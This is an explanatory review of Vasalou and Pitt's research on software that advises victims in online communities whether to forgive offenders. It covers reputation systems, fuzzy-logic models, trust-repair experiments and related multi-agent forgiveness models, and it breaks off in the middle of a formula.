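# Vasalou and Pitt's models of forgiveness in online communities

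## What reputation systems leave out when trust is broken

Between 2005 and 2008, Asimina Vasalou, a doctoral student at Imperial College London, and her supervisor Jeremy Pitt designed software to help members of online communities forgive one another. Online markets and forums already had software that recorded offences and warned other members about them. An offence here means a member breaking a community's rule, usually harming another member. Vasalou and Pitt wanted to add a program that, just after an offence, would assess what had happened, give the victim any good reasons to forgive, and leave the decision to the victim.

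Vasalou and Pitt (2005) first set out the idea in full in *Reinventing Forgiveness*, which drew a model of forgiveness from psychology and sketched how software might use it. In 2006 they and the computer scientist Guillaume Piolle turned the model into a program based on fuzzy logic, a way of computing with rules whose conditions can be partly true. The economist Astrid Hopfensitz then joined Vasalou and Pitt to test the idea in an experiment. *In praise of forgiveness* (Vasalou, Hopfensitz and Pitt, 2008) reported that this kind of help could restore a victim's trust in an offender.

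In this work, trust means the willingness to depend on another party despite the risk of being let down. Earlier researchers had asked how to make members behave well and why some break trust anyway. Vasalou's thesis, *The role of emotions in online social dilemmas*, examines how two people deal with trust that has already broken. It deals mainly with one-off exchanges between strangers who do not expect to meet again, such as a buyer and a seller on eBay. These strangers have a few messages at most to repair the trust, whereas friends who fall out have months.

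### An honest mistake on the record

A reputation system is software that collects feedback on members' past behaviour, combines it and displays the result. On eBay around 2000, buyer and seller could each rate the other 1, 0 or −1 after a sale and add a short comment. The site showed the running total next to each member's screen name. A buyer who will never deal with a seller again cannot reward good service with repeat business, but later buyers can see the rating, and the seller knows that. A seller who deals with strangers therefore has some of the same reasons to be honest as a shop with regular customers.

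eBay's feedback system worked better than one might expect. In *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, Resnick and Zeckhauser examined a large set of eBay data from 1999. They found that people left feedback more than half the time, although they gained little by it, and that a member's record helped predict later performance. The feedback was also almost always positive, far more often than seemed reasonable, so a single negative rating would stand out.

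Suppose a seller of old records has 40 positive ratings and no others, then sends a buyer the wrong disc by mistake. The buyer gives −1, and the seller's total falls to 39. Another seller with the same ratings takes a buyer's money and sends nothing, and that total also falls to 39. Someone who looks only at the totals cannot tell the mistake from the theft. The comments might help, but the buyer writes them and may well still be annoyed.

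Many honest mistakes on eBay presumably never reached the record, because buyers commonly negotiated before leaving a negative rating, and some kept quiet for fear of getting one back. But the feedback system did nothing to help them negotiate. And if people mostly complain in public when talking has failed, a reader has some reason to take any complaint as a sign of something serious.

### The argument for forgiveness

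In 2005 the usual explanations for bad behaviour online were anonymity and the lack of social cues in text. Vasalou and Pitt added another explanation, that communities had turned conduct into numerical ratings. When a community responds to an offence with a rating, the offender has no obvious place to apologise and the victim gets no closure.

The evidence that apology encourages forgiveness is fairly solid. *Forgiveness and Justice*, a review by Exline, Worthington and colleagues (2003) on which Vasalou and Pitt draw, treats the link as well established. In an early pair of experiments, Darby and Schlenker gave schoolchildren stories in which a wrongdoer apologised more or less fully, and the children were more forgiving when the apology was fuller. Institutions other than online ratings get in the way of this too. In a review of how people placate one another, Keltner, Young and Buswell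 (1997) named legal and negotiation practices among the things that prevent it.

Vasalou and Pitt expect that a seller who gets a bad mark for an accident will often be angry, will cooperate less, and may leave a community that seems unjust. They also expect that an offender who is forgiven will often want to make amends. Both expectations rest largely on one experiment, which the psychologists Kelln and Ellard published in 1999.

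Kelln and Ellard led male undergraduates to believe that they had accidentally broken a piece of laboratory equipment. The experimenter then responded with forgiveness, retribution, both or neither. After announcing that the study was over, the experimenter asked the students to deliver some materials to offices around the campus as a favour. Exline and colleagues report that the students who had received only forgiveness complied most, and those who had received only retribution complied least. One explanation comes from equity theory, which holds that people are uneasy when they get more than they deserve. Students who were only forgiven do the favour to make up for the damage, while those who suffered retribution have already made up for it, perhaps more than they should have, and feel no such obligation.

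Kelln and Ellard's result is neat, but their experiment was very different from an online market. The students met the experimenter in person. The study measured willingness to run an errand, so the idea that punished members will leave a community is Vasalou and Pitt's own extension (they say "possibly"). A bigger problem is that the person who forgave also asked for the favour. In a one-off sale the buyer never comes back to ask for anything, so the seller would have to show gratitude immediately, say by posting the right disc at their own expense, or show it to other members of the community. Later research does support the part about resentment. *Offenders feel like victims when their victims don’t forgive them* (Reynolds, 2022) describes a study in which offenders who received no forgiveness came to see themselves as the injured party.

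Vasalou and Pitt acknowledge that forgiveness can also do harm. They cite the philosopher Margaret Holmgren's argument that an offender who escapes punishment also escapes responsibility, and so has a reason to continue. Exline and colleagues add that forgiveness is risky when the offender is untrustworthy and has power over the victim. Even a direct "I forgive you" can backfire with someone who denies having done anything wrong. The benefits Vasalou and Pitt hope for therefore require the offender to accept responsibility and care about what happened.

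Vasalou and Pitt also foresee that members might learn to manipulate the software to avoid punishment they deserve. The software might also make victims harsher. People tend to be more hostile online than face to face, and laying out the facts of a serious offence for someone who is already angry could lead to a grossly disproportionate punishment. To address these risks, they propose recommending forgiveness selectively, with a model that weighs the offence's severity, the offender's intent and record, any amends, the pair's shared history and the victim's empathy.

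### What counts as forgiving

Vasalou and Pitt use the psychologist Michael McCullough's definition of forgiveness as a change of motive. The victim at first wants revenge or wants to avoid the offender, and forgives when constructive and positive motives replace those wishes. Forgiving need not include forgetting the offence, condoning it, trusting the offender again or releasing the offender from accountability, and the victim can forgive an offender who is also punished. A victim can also forgive one offence while older ones still prevent trust. Under this definition, the buyer of the wrong disc could forgive the seller, insist on a refund and leave the bad rating in place.

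Most psychologists draw the boundary in roughly the same place. The public does not. Exline and colleagues cite a telephone survey of 1,002 American adults, in which respondents judged how accurate certain statements about forgiveness were:

| If you really forgive someone, you ... | Very or somewhat accurate |
|---|---|
| would want them released from the consequences | 60% |
| should rebuild the relationship | 73% |
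| should be able to forget what they did | 66% |

This is a practical problem for designers of forgiveness tools, because a victim who reads "you might consider forgiving this member" may well take it as advice to drop the complaint. Vasalou and Pitt anticipated this confusion and planned to address it with clear wording.

The positive half of the definition, which requires goodwill to grow, is also open to question. McCullough and two colleagues followed people for several weeks after someone had wronged them. Typically, people's desire to take revenge on the offender or avoid them faded, but their goodwill did not grow. Psychologists disagree about whether the fading alone is enough to count as forgiveness. If it is not, many people who get over an offence never forgive it in Vasalou and Pitt's sense.

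The definition of forgiveness leaves out trust, yet Vasalou's thesis presents forgiveness as a way to repair trust, and the 2008 experiment tests for an effect on it. These positions are compatible because forgiving someone may make it easier to trust them later. But restored trust is at best indirect evidence of forgiveness, since a victim can also regain trust without forgiving anybody, for example after learning that the seller has made one mistake in 41 sales.

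The definition rests on a moral principle that also comes from Holmgren. Offender and victim have equal value as people, so the victim and the community should judge the act, not the offender's worth. A reputation score makes this hard because it reduces a series of acts to one number attached to a name. Vasalou and Pitt also let the offender's record count against forgiveness, but I think this is consistent with the principle only if the record is used to interpret the act. A first late delivery is probably a slip and a tenth probably isn't, but neither is evidence of the person's worth.

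### DigitalBlush and the missing blush

The forgiveness model was part of a larger project called DigitalBlush. In 2004 Pitt had proposed that software agents trading information could have a state of embarrassment that depended on how other agents evaluated their behaviour. Vasalou and Pitt applied the idea to people, who they suspected behave badly online partly because they feel too little shame or embarrassment there. In their usage, shame comes from falling short of one's own standards, and embarrassment from the fear that others will think badly of one. The project aimed to strengthen both feelings by making community members more aware of themselves and of the people watching. It was intended for a distance-learning community in which students would work in teams and rate one another, and where a typical offence would be failing to deliver promised work.

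Vasalou and Pitt introduce forgiveness through appeasement theory, which they took from Keltner and Buswell's *Embarrassment* (1997). Someone who breaks a social rule and feels embarrassed usually shows it, for example by blushing. Onlookers read the blush as an admission that the person knows the rule and regrets breaking it, and this calms them. They may be amused if the lapse is small, or feel sympathy or forgive if it is serious. In this theory, embarrassment exists because it helps to mend relations, through an exchange in which the offender blushes and the victim forgives.

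Later evidence supports the theory. Feinberg, Willer and Keltner (2011), in *Flustered and Faithful*, found in a series of studies that observers judged visibly embarrassed people to be more considerate of others and were more willing to give them resources. This judgment had some basis. In one study, 57 students described an embarrassing moment on camera, and those who showed more embarrassment also gave away more raffle tickets in a later game, although the correlation was modest (0.27).

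Buyers cannot see an online seller's face. DigitalBlush was meant to convey emotional cues between members, but a blush is valuable partly because people cannot produce one at will. Anyone can type an apology, and whatever replaces the blush online will probably be easier to fake than a real one, so a victim has less reason to be moved by it.

Vasalou, Joinson and Pitt (2006) tested the offender's half of the exchange in *The role of shame, guilt and embarrassment in online social dilemmas*. Students played a game for points on a computer with a partner simulated by the software. The partner gave up 50 points, the game multiplied them by six, and the student decided how much of the resulting 300 to send back. Forty of the 56 students returned less than half, and the analysis covers only them. Twenty of the forty then saw a message pointing out that they had shared less than half of the gains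 they owed to the partner's generosity, while the other twenty saw no message.

The message made students feel more shame, guilt and embarrassment. Those who saw it averaged 6.7 on a combined scale from 3 to 15, against 4.5 for the rest. In the next round, with a new partner, they sent back about 81 points on average, while the others sent about 44. An even split would have been 150, so they were less unfair but still not fair. They also scored higher for apology in the notes they could type to their partners, but that score combined apologies with excuses, which are a poor sign of embarrassment. The partner was a program, so the experiment couldn't show whether a real victim would have forgiven them.

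## How the model decides whether to recommend forgiveness

The forgiveness model covers the victim's response to the offender. Vasalou and Pitt built it in 2005 from separate findings about what makes people more forgiving. In the model, the victim starts out hostile, but six factors, including the severity of the offence and the victim's empathy, can change that attitude.

Their first example comes from the distance-learning community. A student called Nick hands in a team assignment two days late, which will probably lower the whole team's grade. His teammates consider this very serious. But Nick handed in his earlier work on time, and he had several exams the week before. They forgive him, and he offers to do more of the work on the next assignment.

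### Four groups of reasons

Vasalou and Pitt sort the six factors into four groups and describe their effects in numbered proposals. Proposal 1 describes the overall process, in which a hostile victim weighs the circumstances and decides to forgive. The other proposals are numbered 2, 3, 6 and 7 in the paper.

Under Proposal 2, the victim judges an offence by its severity, the offender's intent, and how often and how seriously the offender has offended before. Nick's lateness is severe, but he meant no harm and has no record of late work, so two of the three considerations are in his favour. Offenders who care about what they did are also expected to make amends if forgiven and to withdraw if punished.

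Under Proposal 3, the victim forgives an offender who apologises, makes amends at least as great as the offence, or does both. In another example, Nick contributes poor work to a final project, apologises when his teammates confront him, and spends the next few days rewriting it. They email to thank him. A program could count these amends because they come before the forgiveness. When Nick was late, he offered the extra work only after his teammates had forgiven him, so a program advising them beforehand could at most have predicted the offer.

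Proposal 6 covers the past relationship between victim and offender. The victim forgives if the two have dealt with each other a number of times and the offender's past behaviour has benefited the victim. For example, when Nick hands in a mediocre project, his teammates remember how careful he usually is and decide to forgive him.

Proposal 7 makes the extent of forgiveness depend on empathy. Vasalou and Pitt include empathic embarrassment, the milder embarrassment people feel on someone else's behalf when they imagine being in that person's place. It is stronger when the offender is visibly embarrassed, when the two have met before or are alike, and when the victim embarrasses easily. Nick's teammate Lidia, who has been in a similar situation, sees his embarrassment and becomes more inclined to forgive him. A long record of severe and deliberate offences should remove such feelings altogether.

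Relationship and empathy contribute much less in a one-off sale. The buyer who received the wrong disc has no history with the seller and cannot see the seller's face. The buyer may empathise a little if they once sent somebody the wrong parcel, but any recommendation will depend mostly on the judgment of offence and on what the seller does about the mistake.

### Fifty-six empty cells

The appendix to the 2005 paper has a table for each group. Each input is either high or low, and the table lists every combination, with a space under each for a percentage of forgiveness.

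| Group | Inputs | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment of offence | intent, frequency of past offences, severity | 8 |
| Reparative actions | apology, reparative action, judgment of offence | 8 |
| Relationship | benefits, costs, judgment of offence | 8 |
| Empathy | visible acknowledgment, past interactions, tendency to embarrassment, similar past actions by the victim, judgment of offence | 32 |

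Nick's late assignment falls under low intent, low frequency and high severity. The forgiveness cell for that combination contains only a percent sign, as do the other 55 forgiveness cells. The tables therefore show which circumstances the program would distinguish, but not what it would recommend in any of them.

The tables also omit some details from the proposals. Proposal 2 includes the severity of past offences, but the table has a row only for their frequency, so a member with five trivial lapses would look the same as one with five thefts. Proposal 7 includes the similarity between offender and victim in personality or background, which has no row either.

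Vasalou and Pitt planned to get some of the numbers from the community, because communities differ in what they consider an offence. Someone who adopts a false personality may not bother eBay's members much, but could do real damage in a forum for emotional support. Users of the distance-learning community would answer two surveys. The first would use open-ended questions to produce a list of possible offences, which would become the community's rules. In the second, users would give forgiveness ratings for different levels of intent, severity and frequency, and the ratings they agreed on would go into the judgment of offence table.

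That table has 8 of the 56 cells. Vasalou and Pitt describe no survey or other source for the remaining 48, which include everything about apology, amends, shared history and empathy.

A rating that suits the community can also be wrong for a particular victim. *Forgiveness in Romantic Relationships* cites several studies which found that people forgive less when they see the offence as more severe. Most students might see a late assignment as a nuisance, while a teammate who needs the grade to keep a scholarship sees it as a disaster. A program that uses the community's rating would then recommend forgiveness to that teammate, who is less ready to forgive than most.

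### Whether the reasons add up

Vasalou and Pitt describe the positive motives as adding up to forgiveness, but their proposals are logical conditions joined by "and" or "and/or". In a sum, a generous apology can compensate for a bad record. Conditions joined by "and" don't allow this, because all of them must be met. Read literally, Proposal 3 is also far too lenient, since an apology alone would earn forgiveness for any offence. Vasalou and Pitt clearly don't intend this, because they write elsewhere that an apology that is enough for a mild offence may be too little for a grave one.

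There is decent evidence for using a sum. *Mathematics of Forgiveness* (2002) describes two experiments on how people combine information about intent, apology and how far the harm has since been undone. In both, the results clearly fit summing better than averaging. Suppose a victim's willingness to forgive stands at 7 out of 10 and the offender offers a feeble apology worth 4. If people average, the apology will lower the victim's willingness, but if they sum, it will raise it.

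*Transgression and Atonement* (Knight, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2008) summarises an older experiment by Azar, Mullet and Vinsonneau, which also found that the effects were additive. Whether the offender apologised and whether the harm was continuing had large and roughly equal effects. Intent had a moderate effect, and belonging to the same social group had hardly any. These results give some reason to doubt Vasalou and Pitt's decision to give the judgment of offence the most weight, since intent is part of that judgment and had less effect than apology or repair. However, the experiment did not vary the offender's record, so it doesn't settle how much weight the judgment as a whole should have.

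Vasalou and Pitt relied on a study that suggests the decision to forgive is more complicated than a sum. In *Attributions of Blame and Forgiveness in Romantic Relationships*, Boon and Sulsky (1997) gave 56 undergraduates 40 descriptions of the same hypothetical offence by a dating partner, varying its severity, the partner's intent and how easily the partner could have avoided it. The students rated how much they blamed the partner in each case and how willing they were to forgive. Boon and Sulsky then fitted equations that predicted the ratings from the three factors.

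Nearly half of the equations needed an interaction or a curve. In an interaction, the effect of one cue depends on another, as when intent matters much more for a serious offence than for a trivial one. Each student's judgments were reasonably consistent, and the students weighted the cues differently for blame and for forgiveness. According to Vasalou and Pitt, they also agreed less with one another about forgiveness than about blame. If so, a table of community averages might describe few members. The additive results could still hold on average, since different people's interactions may cancel out.

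Vasalou and Pitt's model doesn't include Boon and Sulsky's cue of avoidability, so its judgment of offence table can't record whether the offender could have prevented the offence. Nick's late assignment shows why the cue might be worth adding. His exams are a reason to think he meant no harm, but he presumably knew about them in advance and could have warned his team. A teammate might accept that he didn't intend to let them down and still be annoyed that he did nothing to prevent it.

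The tables can represent interactions because each combination of inputs has its own percentage. Vasalou and Pitt built in one important interaction by making the judgment of offence an input to the other three tables, so the value of an apology can depend on the offence. Later research supports this choice. *Victim's Perspective of Forgiveness Seeking Behaviors After Transgressions*, which reviews the literature, highlights the same three characteristics of an offence (severity, intent and frequency). It reports that severe offences take more work to repair, and that an apology may not be enough when the offence was intentional.

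The 2005 design has no rule for combining the four percentages into one recommendation. Vasalou and Pitt write only that the program works out the other three and compares them with the judgment of offence. Suppose an offender gets 30% for the judgment of offence, 80% for reparative actions, 70% for relationship and 40% for empathy, and the program recommends forgiveness above 50%. The plain average is 55%, so the program recommends forgiveness. If the judgment of offence makes up half of the total, the result is 47%, and the program doesn't recommend it. The judgment has presumably already lowered the other three percentages through their tables, so giving it extra weight at the end would count it again.

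The model may also penalise the offender twice for the severity of the offence. The victim's initial hostility presumably depends on how severe the offence was. If it does, severity counts against the offender first through that hostility and again in the judgment of offence.

### Fuzzy rules

The judgment of offence table produces a percentage, but the other tables need a judgment that is either high or low, so someone has to choose a cutoff. If the cutoff is 50%, two almost identical offences scored at 49% and 51% would fall under different columns, and the victims might get very different advice. Severity and intent raise the same problem, because people rarely experience them as all or nothing.

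Fuzzy logic avoids the cutoff by letting an offence be severe to a degree between 0 and 1. Vasalou, Pitt and Piolle built a fuzzy inference system in 2006 and applied it to a particular scenario. A companion paper, *Proposing new ways of resolving online conflicts*, presents the theoretical and working models as an addition to existing trust and reputation systems. The 2006 work cites the engineer Michio Sugeno's research on fuzzy control. In a Sugeno-type system, each rule can produce a number, and the system averages these numbers, giving more weight to rules whose conditions are more fully met.

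In a simplified example with two inputs and invented numbers, Nick's lateness is severe to degree 0.8 and intentional to degree 0.2. It is therefore non-severe to degree 0.2 and unintentional to degree 0.8. The program calculates each rule's weight by multiplying the degrees to which its conditions hold.

| Severity | Intent | Weight of the rule | Forgiveness (invented) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
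| High | High | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 10% | 1.6 |
| High | Low | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 60% | 38.4 |
| Low | High | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 40% | 1.6 |
| Low | Low | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 90% | 14.4 |

The weights sum to 1 and the contributions sum to 56, so the program outputs 56%. If Nick had been late largely on purpose, with intent at 0.9, it would output 21%.

The model moves gradually between those two answers. If it used an ordinary high-or-low table with a cutoff at 0.5, raising intent from 0.49 to 0.51 would drop the answer from 60% to 10%. In the fuzzy version, the same increase lowers the answer by one percentage point, from 41.5% to 40.5%.

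With these percentages, the fuzzy system is equivalent to a sum. High severity lowers the answer by 30 points whatever the intent, and high intent lowers it by 50 points whatever the severity, so the calculation reduces to 90 − 30 × severity − 50 × intent. If the designers decided that an offence which is both severe and deliberate deserves no forgiveness, they would change the 10% to 0%. Intent would then matter more when the offence is severe, which is an interaction. The answer for the deliberate version would fall from 21% to 14%, while Nick's original 56% would fall only to 54%. Whether reasons combine by addition therefore depends on the percentages rather than on fuzzy logic itself, and a fuzzy system needs a percentage for every combination, just as the 2005 tables do.

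The method of combining degrees also matters, though less. Many fuzzy systems take the smaller of two degrees instead of multiplying them. With the original percentages, taking the smaller degree gives Nick 54% instead of 56%, and the deliberate version 26% instead of 21%.

Someone also has to supply the degrees, and intent is difficult to judge. An intent of 0.5 is meant for a partly deliberate offence, such as when a student puts off an assignment knowing it might be late. But when a buyer pays for a disc and receives nothing, the seller usually either kept the money on purpose or didn't, and the buyer can't tell which. If the program represents that uncertainty as an intent of 0.5, it will give a lukewarm recommendation that suits neither a thief nor an honest seller whose parcel went missing. The buyer would do better to first ask the seller what happened.

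### Piolle's simulation

Before the fuzzy system was published, Piolle tested a version of the model on simulated offenders and victims (*Forgiveness in multi-agent systems*, 2005). A multi-agent system is a group of programs that act independently and interact with one another. Piolle was concerned that trivial offences often damage relationships in these systems, as they do in online communities. Forgiveness might restore communication between the parties and even improve their performance.

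Piolle formalized Vasalou's theoretical model, built it as a generic software component, and ran it in a simulated society. The social and psychological context significantly affected both how the agents forgave and what Piolle calls the society's "social performance".

The result shows that the model's behaviour depends heavily on its surroundings, which supports Vasalou and Pitt's plan to survey the users of each community. Percentages from students on a distance-learning course would probably be a poor guide to forgiveness between buyers and sellers on eBay. Because simulated agents forgive according to their programming, the result can't show that people forgive in the same way or that a real community would benefit.

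## How the system advises the victim, and what the experiments found

In the 2005 design, each member of the distance-learning community is represented by a moral agent, a personal software assistant. Students, professors and administrators deal with one another through their agents. The moral agent has to deliver a recommendation to forgive before the victim has decided how to respond. Vasalou and Pitt also want the agents to pass on emotional expressions that text would lose, and to learn over time when forgiveness is appropriate.

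Vasalou and Pitt illustrate this with the example of Nick and Lidia. Nick's agent delivers poor work to Lidia's agent, and Lidia reports the offence to her agent. The agent shows her how she has benefited from working with Nick, reminds her that she committed a similar offence a few months ago, and tells her that this is Nick's first offence. Lidia reconsiders and gives him another opportunity.

Everything the agent tells Lidia favours Nick. It doesn't mention how much the poor work will harm her or whether he could have done better, although the model includes severity and intent. An agent that always argued for the offender would probably lose its influence once its owner noticed. The reminder about Lidia's own lapse is meant to make her more sympathetic, and it might, but people who are angry with a teammate may dislike hearing about their own faults from software.

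Lidia's decision is an act of trust as well as forgiveness, because giving Nick another opportunity means depending on him again.

In later work the advice became conditional. Vasalou's thesis describes a "forgiveness intervention mechanism" that assesses the offence and gives the victim reasons to forgive only if the assessment favours the offender. The victim can then consider these reasons before changing the offender's rating.

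### Whether trust comes back

Vasalou and Pitt first tested these ideas on victims with a simpler system that gave no advice. In *Is an apology enough?*, Vasalou, Hopfensitz and Pitt (2007) studied victims of an unintentional offender who was otherwise a good member of the community. One system showed the victim the offender's spotless reputation score from dealings with other members. The other also showed a message of apology and regret from the offender. The system with the apology allowed victims to recover their trust, but only when the offender also acted to repair the harm.

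It is a little surprising that the apology was needed, because a spotless history should already be reassuring. The record seller, for example, had 40 good sales and no bad ones. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple rule from probability theory, estimates the chance that the next sale goes well by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the seller's history. That chance is 41/42, or about 98%, before the wrong disc and 41/43, or about 95%, after it, so a buyer who goes by the history should hardly change their mind. If the seller had made only two earlier sales, both good, the chance would fall from 75% to 60%, and the buyer would have good reason to be warier.

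The 2008 experiment asked whether a victim's trust in an unintentional or occasional offender can recover, and which kind of system lets the victim assess such an offender fairly. Vasalou and colleagues compared three systems:

- a reputation system alone
- a reputation system with an apology forum, which might show the offender's apology to the victim
- a reputation system with an apology forum and a forgiveness component, which showed the victim evidence of the offender's trustworthiness as the system judged it

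The apology restored trust only after the offender cooperated in a later interaction. The forgiveness component restored trust both immediately after the offence and in the later interaction.

The delay makes sense if victims treat an apology as a promise, which means little until the offender keeps it. In a field study on eBay's German site, the economist Johannes Abeler and colleagues found that an apology persuaded buyers to withdraw neutral and negative ratings more effectively than an offer of money did. That result need not conflict with the delay, because withdrawing a rating, unlike trusting the seller again, doesn't expose the buyer to another loss.

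The delay is awkward for one-off sales, because the seller has no later sale to prove the apology was sincere. The forgiveness component doesn't depend on a later sale. Its immediate effect could still matter, because the buyer has to decide soon after the sale how to rate the seller.

It is harder to tell why the component works, because it gives the victim both evidence about the offender and the system's favourable verdict. Victims may regain trust because they have better information, or because they defer to the website, in which case they would presumably also defer to it when it was wrong. A fourth system that listed the same evidence without a verdict could have separated these explanations. None of the three systems had the component without the apology forum, so the component may need an apology to work.

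Trusting the seller immediately also carries a risk. Suppose that another purchase would gain the buyer £10 if the seller is honest and lose £40 if not. The purchase is worthwhile only if the chance that the seller is honest exceeds 80%. A buyer who waits to see whether the right disc arrives gets some evidence of the seller's honesty at no further risk. A buyer who trusts the seller immediately because of the component gives up that evidence, so the system needs to be right about more than four in five of the offenders it recommends trusting.

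Vasalou and colleagues designed the study around offenders who deserved a second chance, so its results don't show what would happen if the component vouched for a deliberate cheat. In that case, a quick recovery of trust would be harmful. The results also concern trust rather than forgiveness.

### Prompting the offender

An apology helped only when the offender cooperated later, so software that made offenders more cooperative would be useful. The thesis includes an experiment on this, apparently the one published in 2006. Some of the students who had kept most of 300 points saw a message saying so, which was meant to direct their attention back to themselves and what they had done. People who aren't thinking about themselves tend to feel less shame, guilt and embarrassment, and Vasalou and colleagues argued that people easily lose this self-focus online.

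They therefore first made the students less self-aware. The students sat in a dimly lit room and played under pseudonyms, and each believed their partner was at another British university. The message appeared only after a student had returned less than half of the points, when it was too late to change the decision. The comparison is fair because the researchers treated both groups identically until then. The groups had also returned similar amounts, an average of 61 points among those who then saw the message and 56 among the rest.

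The students who had seen the message were fairer in the next round, but the evidence for a difference between the groups is weaker than their averages suggest. Vasalou and colleagues report a Mann-Whitney *U* of 132.5 with 20 students in each group, which corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.03 in a one-sided test and 0.07 in a two-sided test, ignoring ties. They had predicted the direction, so a one-sided test is defensible, but the experiment needs a larger replication.

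Vasalou and colleagues also expected, wrongly, that the students who became fairer would apologise less in the second round because they would have less to apologise for. These students still scored higher for apology than the others, at 3.9 against 2.9, although the gap had narrowed. They were still returning much less than half, so perhaps they felt they had something to apologise for.

The students who saw the message treated their next partner better, while the partner they had short-changed got at most a typed note. The experiment is some evidence that a prompt can improve an offender's later conduct, but much weaker evidence that the offender will make amends to the victim, which is what the victims in the 2007 study needed.

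It is also unclear whether shame, guilt or embarrassment caused the improvement. Students may have taken the message as a hint about what the researchers wanted and acted on it without feeling much. Measuring whether the students who felt worst also became the fairest would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

### When encouraging forgiveness does harm

In 2005, Vasalou and Pitt called for a coherent model of forgiveness and careful, responsible advice to guard against members who manipulate the system. This is sensible but general, and a patient thief could still manipulate it. Suppose a seller completes 40 cheap sales honestly, takes £500 for a camera that doesn't exist, and immediately apologises for a "lost parcel". The seller has a good record and has apologised, and the theft looks like an accident.

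The fuzzy rules might not catch this. With the invented percentages used earlier for Nick's late assignment, an offence of the greatest severity that appears almost entirely accidental (severity 1, intent 0.1) gets 55%. With a threshold of 50%, the program would recommend forgiving the thief. A designer could make the rules harsher for expensive losses, but then the program would stop recommending forgiveness for honest sellers whose valuable parcels really go missing. Requiring a refund before the program recommends anything seems better, because a thief who gives the money back has gained nothing.

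Vasalou and Pitt respond to the worry about withholding deserved punishment by saying that a victim can forgive an offender who is still punished. The later design makes forgiveness and punishment harder to separate, because it presents reasons to forgive just before the victim reconsiders the offender's rating, and is partly meant to protect accidental offenders from unfair ratings. If it works, many victims will presumably leave milder ratings, which reduces the punishment.

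In 2005 Vasalou and Pitt had no specific remedy for the danger that a list of facts would harden a victim's judgment of a grave offence. The conditional version partly addresses this by withholding the list when the program's assessment is unfavourable to the offender. But victims who are used to receiving reasons to forgive will notice when none appear. They may take the absence as the system's condemnation of the offender, which could easily harden the judgment of someone who is already furious.

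### Advice for designers

After the experiments, Vasalou and Riegelsberger (2008), in *Recovering trust and avoiding escalation*, proposed three criteria for designing mechanisms that repair trust in trading systems, and used them to assess two existing systems. eBay has a mechanism of roughly this kind, called feedback revision, which lets a seller who has dealt with a buyer's complaint ask the buyer to revise a negative rating.

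Vasalou, Riegelsberger and Joinson (2009), in *The application of forgiveness in social system design*, extended the advice to social systems more generally and offered five provisions for designers. The blogger bjarratt (2010), in *The Application of Forgiveness in a Social System Design*, summarises them along these lines:

1. Respect the fact that forgiveness takes place between two people. Notify the offender and allow a grace period for a response.
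2. Support the things that motivate forgiveness. Help the victim and the community to assess the offender's intent, apology, and past and present actions, and give the offender the tools to apologise adequately.
3. Increase public awareness by making the offence public, so that the community can learn from it.
4. Build in flexibility, so that victims can retract decisions about trust and accountability.
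5. Use the offender's history to keep victims from jumping to conclusions about motive.

The grace period is probably the most useful of these for one-off sales. If the buyer has to wait a week before rating the seller, the seller can apologise and send the right disc within the same transaction. The buyer then sees the apology backed by action, which restored trust in 2007, and doesn't need to risk a second purchase to find out whether the seller meant it.

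Making offences public works against the grace period. If the site immediately announces that a seller sent the wrong disc, the seller suffers some of the harm that the grace period was supposed to prevent. The site could wait and publish only the offences that remain unresolved, but then a seller who regularly sends faulty goods, and replaces them only for the buyers who complain, would appear to have a perfect record. The site could also publish resolved offences and mark them as resolved, which would preserve the information but do some harm to honest sellers.

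The 2009 paper is also stricter than the original design about when forgiveness is appropriate. According to bjarratt, it holds that forgiveness shouldn't be unconditional but should follow once the offender has acknowledged responsibility and made amends, and that even then it can't be mandatory. Nick had done neither when Lidia's agent began listing reasons to forgive him. Under the later advice, the agent would first have told Nick about the complaint and given him time to respond.

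bjarratt doubts that many communities would be willing to run such a system, and thinks that it suits sites such as eBay and Amazon better than forums. A troll whom a forum bans can simply open another account. The objection is fair for people who join a forum to cause trouble, since they don't want forgiveness. It has less force for ordinary members, because a new account has no good record for the system to cite, which gives them a reason to stay and repair the old one.

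Later research on harassment gives some reason to look beyond trading sites. *The Design Space for Online Restorative Justice Tools* (2025), a case study of a tool called ApoloBot, cites research in which victims from various social groups and countries strongly preferred apology among the remedies studied. The paper also supports part of bjarratt's doubt, since moderators have to make an extra effort to learn a new system, especially when they already have a lot of content to moderate.

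## Other computational approaches and Pitt's later use of the idea

In Vasalou and Pitt's designs, software advises the person who decides whether to forgive. Other researchers wanted software agents that could forgive one another, since an agent is of little use if its owner has to settle every dispute. Marsh and Briggs (2009), in *Examining trust, forgiveness and regret as computational constructs*, extended an early formal model of trust to cover regret and forgiveness. Burete, Bădică and Bădică, in *Reputation Model with Forgiveness Factor for Semi-Competitive E-Business Agent Societies*, added a rule that raises a poor reputation over time. Lenaerts, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2016), in *Conditions for the Evolution of Apology and Forgiveness*, simulated competing strategies to find out when apology and forgiveness survive.

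| Approach | Forgiveness begins when | Who decides | How a cheat could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasalou and Pitt | the circumstances favour the offender | the victim, with advice | make a theft look like an accident |
| Marsh and Briggs | a waiting time has passed, unless trust fell too low | the victim's agent, subject to its owner | profess regret |
| Burete and colleagues | three time units pass without a contract | a fixed rule | cheat, then wait |
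| Lenaerts and colleagues | the offender makes a costly apology | each agent's strategy | cheat repeatedly, if apologies are cheap |

### Regret and waiting

Marsh and Briggs explain their idea with a story. While Alice and Steve are away canoeing, Alice's software agent leaks private information about Steve. Steve's agent demands an explanation, and Alice's agent expresses regret. Steve's agent lowers its trust in Alice's agent and tells the agents of Steve's close friends, which stop sharing information about Steve with Alice's agent. Over time, Steve's agent restores access but monitors Alice's agent more closely. When Steve comes home, he can accept what his agent did or overrule it. Marsh and Briggs use everyday words such as "regret" partly so that Steve can understand his agent's explanation.

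Marsh later set out the calculation in a textbook chapter, *And so, to Calculations* (2021). Trust runs from −1, complete distrust, to just under 1. The victim's regret depends on how far the outcome fell short of expectations and how much that mattered. The offender's regret plays the part of an apology. Right after the offence, the victim's agent subtracts this amount from its trust:

(threshold + trust) ÷ understanding × (victim's regret − offender's regret)

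The threshold is the trust the agent needs before it will cooperate, and understanding is a number that the designer chooses. After a waiting time, the agent adds this amount:

(offender's regret − victim's regret + importance of the relationship) ÷ unforgivingness × earlier trust

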